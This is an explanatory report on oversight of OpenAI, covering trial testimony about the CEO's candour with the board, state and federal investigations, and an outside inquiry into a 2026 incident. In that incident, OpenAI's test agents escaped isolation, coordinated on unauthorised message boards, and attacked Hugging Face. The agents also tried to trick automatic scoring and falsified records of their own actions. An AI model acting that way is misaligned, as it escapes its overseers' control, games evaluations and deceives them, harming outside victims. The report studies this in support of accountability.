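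She also repeated under oath her account of how she found out about ChatGPT. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) report that she saw screenshots on Twitter. According to the Business Insider report that Slashdot quotes, she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Both versions may be true, and Altman didn't tell her in either. She said that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and that this had persuaded her that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee the company.

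McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She had also heard that others at the company were copying the dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she appeared nervous and at times spoke haltingly. Her most useful point was that OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to resist pressure from investors, could do so only if the company's leaders kept it informed.

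### Altman's answers

Altman took the stand on 12 May. He accepted that he and the board had disagreed sharply and that there had been "a breakdown of trust", but said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board." He said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings. When Molo mentioned McCauley's accusation of a "toxic culture of lying", Altman replied that he wasn't aware of it in those words (KTVU's *Live updates*).

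Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, Ruwitch reports. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". These answers reveal little. A reply to Murati's specific claim about the legal department would have been much more informative, but neither KTVU's log nor Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) records one.

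Taylor, the board's chair and the remaining overseer of the WilmerHale review, finished testifying just before Altman began. KTVU notes his appearance but does not report anything he said about the dismissal. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified later that day that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so he could not speak about what the old directors had faced. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on AI safety, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

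### An expert who assumed the facts

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofit boards normally work. Molo asked him to assume a series of facts that Molo expected to prove, including that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board can't accept such conduct, even if the model turns out to be safe. He also said that a chief executive's failure to give the board complete and reliable information is unacceptable.

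Schizer's testimony is therefore not evidence that Altman did any of this. It is relevant to the hardest phrase to interpret in the 2024 summary, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Schizer told jurors that a board may appropriately dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. In The Mendocino Voice's account, he didn't say that a board must do so, even though he was a paid witness for Musk.

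### The testimony beside the 2024 summary

The sworn evidence supports most of what OpenAI's committee published in March 2024. It also gives the details of Altman's alleged conduct, which the committee left out.

| The committee's summary | Sworn evidence |
|---|---|
| A breakdown in trust led to the dismissal | Confirms it: Toner, McCauley and Altman all described one |
| The old board gave its real reasons in public | Confirms that candour was the main complaint, and adds executives' complaints and "manipulation of board processes" |
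| The directors thought dismissal would ease management problems, and didn't expect it to destabilise the company | Fits Sutskever's account: he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way" |
| Worries about product safety or security, or the pace of development, did not cause the dismissal | Partly supports it, but one alleged lie concerned a safety review |
| The directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a hearing for Altman | Confirms it: Sutskever called the process rushed and hadn't checked his sources |
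| The board acted within its discretion, and Altman's conduct didn't mandate removal | Leaves it open: nobody at the trial had to decide this |

WilmerHale's finding on safety is the hardest to reconcile with the testimony. Murati's phrase "completely management related" supports it, and neither Toner nor McCauley is reported to have said that the board thought a particular product was dangerous. But McCauley also testified that doubts about the nonprofit's oversight were growing when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" for AI safety. The committee's wording may therefore be accurate but still mislead readers about how much safety had to do with the dispute.

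Sutskever also described events that the committee hadn't mentioned, from the days after the dismissal. That weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. He didn't know which side had started the talks, which soon ended because of practical obstacles. He opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. He also recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner replying that this would be consistent with its mission. This account helps to explain why employees and investors lost confidence in the board so quickly, though it doesn't bear on Altman's honesty.

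### What happened to the law firm's material

In February 2026 Musk's lawyers asked the judge to keep the WilmerHale review from the jury. They argued that OpenAI would offer a one-sided summary while limiting scrutiny of the review's scope and independence, and that jurors might defer to a prominent firm's reputation (PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026)).

Gonzalez Rogers largely agreed. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. She did not let defence witnesses say that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, and she saw no basis for admitting the press release about the results. Allowing this evidence, she wrote, would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

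It is unclear whether Musk's lawyers obtained WilmerHale's interview notes or other working papers. They complained of "selective privilege disclosures", which suggests that OpenAI had revealed some protected material and withheld the rest. The judge noted the complaint in her order but did not describe what OpenAI had produced or rule on whether it had waived privilege. The five exhibits in dispute were a set of resolutions, the press release, two batches of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None appears to record what witnesses told the law firm.

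The ruling hurt both sides. OpenAI couldn't tell jurors that an outside firm had found no conduct that mandated Altman's removal. Jurors also didn't hear that the same firm had confirmed the old board's account of its reasons, which would have helped Musk. Taylor knew more about the review than any other director, but as a witness he could say almost nothing about it.

### The verdict and the appeal

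On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

The statute of limitations gave Musk two or three years to sue, depending on the claim. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI tried to prove that any harm to him had happened before 2021. Musk testified that he had worried earlier, but that the wrong came with Microsoft's investment in 2023. He argued that suspecting a thief is after your car is different from the theft itself. The jurors didn't accept this. Fortune (2026) reports that they didn't rule on the merits of his complaint, and The Decoder (2026) reports that the verdict form has answers only to questions about timing.

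The verdict therefore doesn't show whether the directors' complaints about Altman were true. Jurors could decide whether Musk had missed his deadline without forming an opinion about what Altman told the board. A verdict on the merits wouldn't have settled the question either, because jurors could have believed all of Toner's testimony and still found that Musk's donations came with no conditions, or doubted her and found that OpenAI had misused charitable assets.

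Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The status of the appeal is unclear. Winning would be hard, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said so much evidence supported this finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (DW).

### A lawsuit as a way of finding out

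This lawsuit had a great advantage over the law-firm review because people with opposing interests questioned the same witnesses. Molo brought out Sutskever's accusations, and Eddy showed how little Sutskever had checked them. Molo also got Sutskever to say that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his lawyers. Readers can consider all of this when deciding how much to believe him, which they can't do for anyone WilmerHale interviewed.

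But lawyers ask questions to win, so Molo gained more from asking Altman whether he was trustworthy than from taking him slowly through each incident in the memo, as an investigator would have done. Tech Brew reports that Altman's lawyers complained afterwards of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations". Musk also had credibility problems as the owner of a competitor, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) judged that both sides were damaged.

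Gonzalez Rogers also excluded as hearsay a *Wall Street Journal* article about the dismissal and posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. That was fair to the defendants, who couldn't cross-examine an article, but an investigator could have used both as leads and interviewed the people involved.

The lawsuit was also slow. About twenty months after the dismissal, Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over the documents, and the trial ended ten months later. By his deposition, Sutskever couldn't remember exactly what D'Angelo had asked him for, or when. Altman ran OpenAI throughout, and the company completed its restructuring before any juror heard from the directors who had dismissed him.

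Few other people could have brought this case. Musk could sue because he had been a major donor, and he could afford to litigate for more than two years. Schizer alone had charged an estimated $300,000 to $375,000 by the time he testified. If Musk had settled before the court unsealed the evidence, much of this testimony might have remained secret. Sutskever's lawyers, for example, had marked his deposition highly confidential from the outset.

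## State and federal investigations of OpenAI, 2024–26

The attorneys general of Delaware and California can act against OpenAI because they supervise charities and a charity controls the company. Unlike Musk, they don't need to have given it money. They reviewed OpenAI's restructuring plan for more than a year and allowed it, with conditions, in October 2025. Other authorities have investigated the company for other reasons, and California sued it in November 2026. All of these authorities had the legal power to demand documents, which WilmerHale lacked, but they have told the public little about how OpenAI's directors and executives behaved.

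### Why two states supervise OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents its beneficiaries. Delaware News describes those beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

California has authority because OpenAI operates and holds assets there. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company sets out that state law makes the attorney general responsible for supervising charitable trusts, including nonprofits from other states that do business in California. A coalition petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website cites California cases holding that all the assets of such a nonprofit belong to its charitable purpose. On this view, the attorney general has a duty to protect those assets.

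OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in a May letter that it complied fully with the law. It also noted arguments about the extent of his office's authority and which state's law applied. The October agreement avoids settling those arguments. It defines the directors' duties by Delaware law but sends disputes to a court in San Francisco.

### The review of the restructuring

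Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California Attorney General Bonta's investigation took about a year and a half, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Under the original plan, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business. After both officials pressed the company, it proposed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control, and the officials spent the following months negotiating the terms with OpenAI.

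Bonta and Jennings were reviewing a transaction, so they had to decide whether the nonprofit would get a fair price and keep its mission. They could do that without finding out whether Altman had deceived the old board. Neither Jennings's announcement nor the California agreement mentions Altman's dismissal.

The California agreement contains promises but no findings. Bonta relied on what OpenAI had told him and agreed not to object, on condition that the company hadn't left out any material facts. That condition could still matter. According to the Economic Security Project, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public and evidence from Musk's lawsuit.

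### The Safety and Security Committee

The most important clauses concern the committee that Zico Kolter chairs. Under the California agreement:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and it oversees safety and security in the development and release of models across the whole group.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the business gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions in this area.
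- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The chair can't be a director of the business, but may observe every meeting of its board and board committees.
- The chair receives the information that the business's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security.

These powers are strong on paper, because the committee doesn't have to persuade executives that a model is dangerous or wait for it to fail a test. But the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to publish the contract, only to give it to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that the company hadn't publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders don't know which decisions need the committee's approval.

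The chair's right to information is limited to what the company's directors receive. If a chief executive withholds information from the directors, as Toner and McCauley testified that Altman did, the chair won't receive it either. Another clause lets the nonprofit ask for the company's staff and research when it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the company disagrees. A committee that distrusted the executives could use this clause to talk to engineers directly. As of September 2026, though, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so they would be invoking the clause against a company they also direct.

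Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in Musk's case is a partial answer. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so it is hard to tell whether the delays were routine or the committee had overruled anyone.

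Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to help with oversight, even though the committee's members are part-time directors. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. This is awkward because a thorough investigation would cover the committee's own conduct, including whether anyone had warned it about earlier failures to contain the agents and what it had done in response.

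### Notice to the states

The nonprofit owns only about 26 percent of the business, as CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports. It can appoint the company's directors through a special class of shares. Many of the remaining clauses protect that arrangement.

The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to:

- a change of control of the business;
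- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its rights as holder of the special shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The 21 days don't start until the notice contains all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts to assess it at the nonprofit's expense. OpenAI must also notify him before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. Jennings's announcement doesn't define the "significant changes in corporate governance" that require advance notice to Delaware.

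None of California's four triggers for 21 days' notice covers the dismissal of a chief executive. The board could repeat the events of November 2023, or commission another law-firm review, without giving that notice. A duty to tell the attorney general after a dismissal, and to show him the results of any review, would have been a small burden on OpenAI. The states could object that requiring notice beforehand would let politicians interfere in ordinary management, and a board that has lost trust in its chief executive may need to act quickly.

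### Continuing oversight

Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before these meetings. The agreement doesn't require either side to publish what they discuss. The public is supposed to get an annual report on the company's progress towards its mission.

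If OpenAI breaks a promise, Bonta can go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and he reserved all his other legal rights. But the agreement sets no penalties, and some promises leave a lot to OpenAI's judgement. For example, most of the company's directors must be independent, but its own board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards, and that each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. A court applying the *Oracle* standard would want to know more about such ties.

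Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, although the coalition still thought it contrary to OpenAI's mission. By September 2026 the coalition was less satisfied. OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director the states required and had about a month left to do so. The first annual report was due at about the same time.

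### The Securities and Exchange Commission inquiry

In February 2024, while WilmerHale was still investigating Altman's dismissal, the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The newspaper said the agency had subpoenaed the company in December 2023 and was looking at Altman's internal communications. US securities law forbids deceiving investors in private companies, such as OpenAI, as well as listed ones.

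It is unclear how this inquiry ended. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, and it can close one with a private letter to the company. When outsiders hear nothing, the staff may have found no wrongdoing, failed to prove what they suspected, or still be working.

WilmerHale's review doesn't settle whether OpenAI misled investors, because it found only that the company's statements to them weren't a motive for Altman's dismissal. Investors could have received false or misleading information without the directors noticing.

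### Subpoenas from the states

By the summer of 2026, state attorneys general were also using consumer-protection laws against OpenAI. In June, 42 states demanded records about advertising, health data, and how ChatGPT treats children and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Those demands concerned the product, but Florida's suit the same month came closer to governance. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and Altman of "suppressing internal safety warnings".

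The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led to further demands. Most subpoenas of this kind stay private, but Alabama published one that its Attorney General's Office issued in August, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). It contains 16 requests. OpenAI had to identify everyone involved in the attack or the tests that led to it, describe its safety measures, and produce documents about similar incidents. If any relevant document no longer existed, the company had to say who had destroyed it, when and why.

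Alabama also asked OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce the related documents. An investigator would want to interview these people first, and a law firm might never hear from them. The drawback is that OpenAI would have to draw up a list of its internal critics to comply.

A subpoena doesn't override attorney-client privilege, but Alabama required OpenAI to provide a privilege log, a list of each document it withheld with the date, subject, author, recipients and reason for withholding it. If an investigator made the same demand about Altman's dismissal, the log might show which directors had received written legal advice and when. It would be less useful for learning about WilmerHale's findings, which the firm delivered orally.

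### From subpoena to lawsuit in California

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its business.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. He also alleges that the company thwarted his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external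 communications".

If that is right, Bonta sued before OpenAI had given him the internal emails and board minutes that would show who knew what. This fits the wording of the complaint, in which he alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them may not matter much in a consumer-protection case, but it is crucial for anyone investigating governance, because managers who ignore a warning have failed in a different way from managers who never received it.

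Even so, the investigation revealed new information. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap is significant, even though the two figures may not count exactly the same things.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri's first point doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI withheld documents, and the second contradicts it.

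The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of improper gains, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted one violation per misled user. The court orders could matter more than the penalties, since they could change how OpenAI tests its models.

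The case was still at an early stage in late November. Bonta had just defended it in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but declined to comment further. The New York Post had reported that the investigation had lasted months, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

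Most of what is known about the FTC's demands comes from one unnamed source, quoted by Curi (2026) in the Axios report *Scoop*. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, its version of a subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. It wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make top executives testify.

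Members of Congress have also asked questions. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, Representative Greg Casar wrote that it looked like the firing of whistleblowers and promised to send the company "a demand for transparency" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). It is unclear whether he sent it. OpenAI could legally ignore a letter from one member. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena and hold public hearings without suspecting that anyone broke a particular law. Those powers would suit a governance breakdown better than the FTC's remit does, but the majority party usually decides whether a committee uses them.

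### What the public learns at each stage

Most such investigations follow roughly the same course, though an authority can skip stages. California apparently did so when it sued before getting the documents it wanted.

| Stage | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Staff gather public information and may ask the company to cooperate voluntarily | Often nothing, unless the authority announces the investigation or someone leaks it |
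| Demand | The authority orders the company to produce documents and answer questions | Varies: Alabama published its subpoena, California announced one, and the FTC's became known through a source |
| Documents | The company negotiates over the scope, hands over files and logs what it withholds | Usually nothing |
| Testimony | Government lawyers question people under oath, normally in private | Usually nothing |
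| Closure | The authority drops the matter | Often nothing |
| Settlement | The company accepts terms, frequently without admitting wrongdoing | The terms, and sometimes a short account of the facts |
| Suit | The authority files a complaint, and both sides exchange evidence | The allegations at once, and some of the evidence later if the case continues |

The most informative stages for an investigator are therefore the least visible to everyone else. There are good reasons for this. A witness may speak more freely in private, and many people under investigation have done nothing wrong. In the Hugging Face case, a detailed account of how the agents escaped could also help someone attack other systems. But these reasons are weaker once an investigation has ended, when an authority could publish a summary without names or technical details.

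### The limits of compulsory powers

A company that receives a subpoena can dispute its scope, redact documents and claim privilege, and an authority that wants more usually has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. California's suit also lets Bonta seek the documents through discovery, but that could take many months.

Public authorities have an advantage over private groups in getting information from employees. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI whom Nolan quotes, says existing law protects whistleblowers in California who go to the government or complain inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders. An OpenAI engineer with doubts about an executive therefore has more legal protection when talking to Bonta's staff than to an outside safety group.

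The agencies' limited remits are a more serious problem. The FTC can investigate whether a company treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and the SEC whether it misled investors, but neither is responsible for finding out whether directors could trust their chief executive. Charity law comes closest because it concerns the duties of a nonprofit's directors. Delaware and California, however, used it in 2024 and 2025 to decide whether to allow a restructuring. Bonta's 2026 suit concerns safety culture, but its claims are based on consumer and nuisance law.

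Politics affects which cases the authorities take up. Most state attorneys general, including Bonta, are elected and benefit from being seen to confront a famous company. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, according to Curi. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that news of the FTC's investigation came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. Political influence doesn't make the allegations false, but it lets companies dismiss a justified investigation as politics, and it means the public can't assume that an authority dropped a case for lack of evidence.

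Bonta also has a conflict of interest. In October 2025 he said his concessions from OpenAI would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Just over a year later he accused the company of doing the opposite. Anyone examining why OpenAI's oversight failed would have to ask whether the 2025 agreement was too weak and whether his office had used its quarterly meetings well. He has little incentive to raise those questions in a complaint, and no court will require him to answer them. If he and OpenAI settle, the public may get new promises without learning why the earlier ones didn't work.

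## OpenAI, 2026: an outside safety inquiry and the dismissal of three researchers

In July 2026, AI agents working on cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and hundreds joined the attack. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. About five weeks after those researchers published their report, OpenAI dismissed their technical contact at the company and two of his colleagues. It denies that it punished any of the three for raising safety concerns or working with outsiders.

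### How the outside inquiry came about

OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, to conduct the inquiry, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had been arguing for such inquiries, urging AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents clearly defy their developers' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

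The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They took no payment from OpenAI, but the company gave them free use of its models for the analysis. METR (2026) estimates in its copy of the report that this use would have cost about $400,000.

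OpenAI also ran its own investigation and published the results on the same day. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, and that the outside researchers' work informed the company's analysis. The three outside researchers hadn't seen this report before it came out, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover checking it. A reader of both reports might easily have assumed that the independent one confirmed the company's.

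### The seven questions

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms on 29 July. The investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. These six questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for a seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR answered that it had, because many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which led the agents to look for ways to cheat.

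The agreement left out a great deal:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how OpenAI could correct it;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the intrusion went;
- whether the agents had used the same channel to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

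These exclusions removed almost everything a governance investigator would want to know. The three could reconstruct what the agents did, but it wasn't their job to find out whether a manager had been warned and what he did about it.

Axios reported the earlier warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It told the investigators that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on that date. They had no mandate to check whether this was the first time. Several OpenAI researchers also told them that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This doesn't prove that anyone senior knew about the boards in May, but an investigator with a wider remit would have asked whether they did.

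OpenAI's choice of dates was defensible for an inquiry into the attack itself, since Hugging Face also reports that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI also described the message boards from before the period under review and an intrusion into its own systems that continued after 13 July. One of the investigators wrote in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that the investigators' work had begun a week before that talk. They therefore learned during the inquiry about important events that they had agreed not to examine, and the public had only OpenAI's account of those events.

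### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigators were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, for a total of six days, because the data behind their early drafts had gaps.

The extra time made a large difference. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added almost 1,200, which it selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether the collection was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

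If OpenAI had limited the investigators to two days, they would have published a less detailed report about a sample that the company had chosen. OpenAI deserves credit for letting them come back, but it had no obligation to do so.

They also had no power to demand anything. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for more data and got it several times. They couldn't question the main model behind the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and the company said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mostly about the agents' behaviour and how the company had assembled the data, and found them forthcoming. Their remit didn't call for interviews with executives or directors.

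Another limitation was that the investigators had to rely on one of the models they were investigating. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had.

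### What the investigators reported

They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could trick it. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead, partly because they were generally inclined to help one another. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions, apparently as experiments.

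This is valuable evidence about a failure of an AI system, but readers learn much less from it about a governance breakdown. It shows how the agents reasoned, but not who at OpenAI decided to run the test, who was watching it or who could have stopped it.

### What OpenAI could remove from the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the investigation, which the investigators had at the outset secured the right to describe. At the top of the report, they say that OpenAI removed nothing important except where the text notes it. One noted redaction concerns how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. The investigators also changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to other feedback from OpenAI. They don't list those changes, so readers can't judge whether the feedback softened the report.

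Even so, METR had more freedom than it had two months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

The right to disclose redactions helps readers only up to a point. METR later had a similar right at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. Readers knew that evidence was missing, but they still had to take the conclusions on trust.

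### Objections to the terms

Nolan reports that critics faulted OpenAI for giving METR too little time and access. On the forum LessWrong, a reader responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for setting "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a neutral party with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes. If that didn't happen, the reader suggested, legislators should consider forcing companies to submit to such inquiries after serious incidents.

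The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, were more positive. They thanked OpenAI's staff for making time during a busy period and called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations of this kind.

Both views are reasonable because they are based on different comparisons. The report was far more open than the 400 words OpenAI published about the WilmerHale review in 2024. Readers can see the questions, the dates, the sources of data, the number of people interviewed and a long list of weaknesses. But OpenAI had far more control over the inquiry than a company has over a public accident investigation. It chose the investigator, negotiated the questions, supplied the data and made the final decisions about confidential material.

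METR's refusal of payment removes one obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on AI companies for access, and a company it embarrasses may not invite it back. Nothing in the report suggests that this affected the findings, and the report's frankness about its limits is evidence that it didn't. But outsiders can't rule it out, and this concern wouldn't arise with a public investigator who didn't need an invitation.

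### How OpenAI disclosed the other incidents

Besides targeting Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months, and the public found out only when independent researchers revealed it, according to Nolan. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

In the last days of September or on 1 October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". In one case, its agents had targeted the Australian government for the second time. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected.

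It's hard to judge from these facts how quickly OpenAI acted in each case. Some of the incidents may have come to light only during the review, in which case the company could hardly have warned anyone sooner. But OpenAI reportedly did know about the German wiki. It is unclear who decided to stay silent, or whether the question ever reached the directors.

An organisation that receives a notice can check its own systems, but without public disclosure, other people may learn nothing about what happened. The number of notices is hard to compare with the incident counts that came out in California's investigation, since one incident can affect several organisations.

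METR's agreement barred it from asking whether the agents had used the same message board against other targets, so in August it could not tell the public whether Hugging Face was the only victim.

### The dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies endorsed that idea in an open letter in July.

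OpenAI said at first that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). According to Nolan, the Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, and Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI didn't name the organisation.

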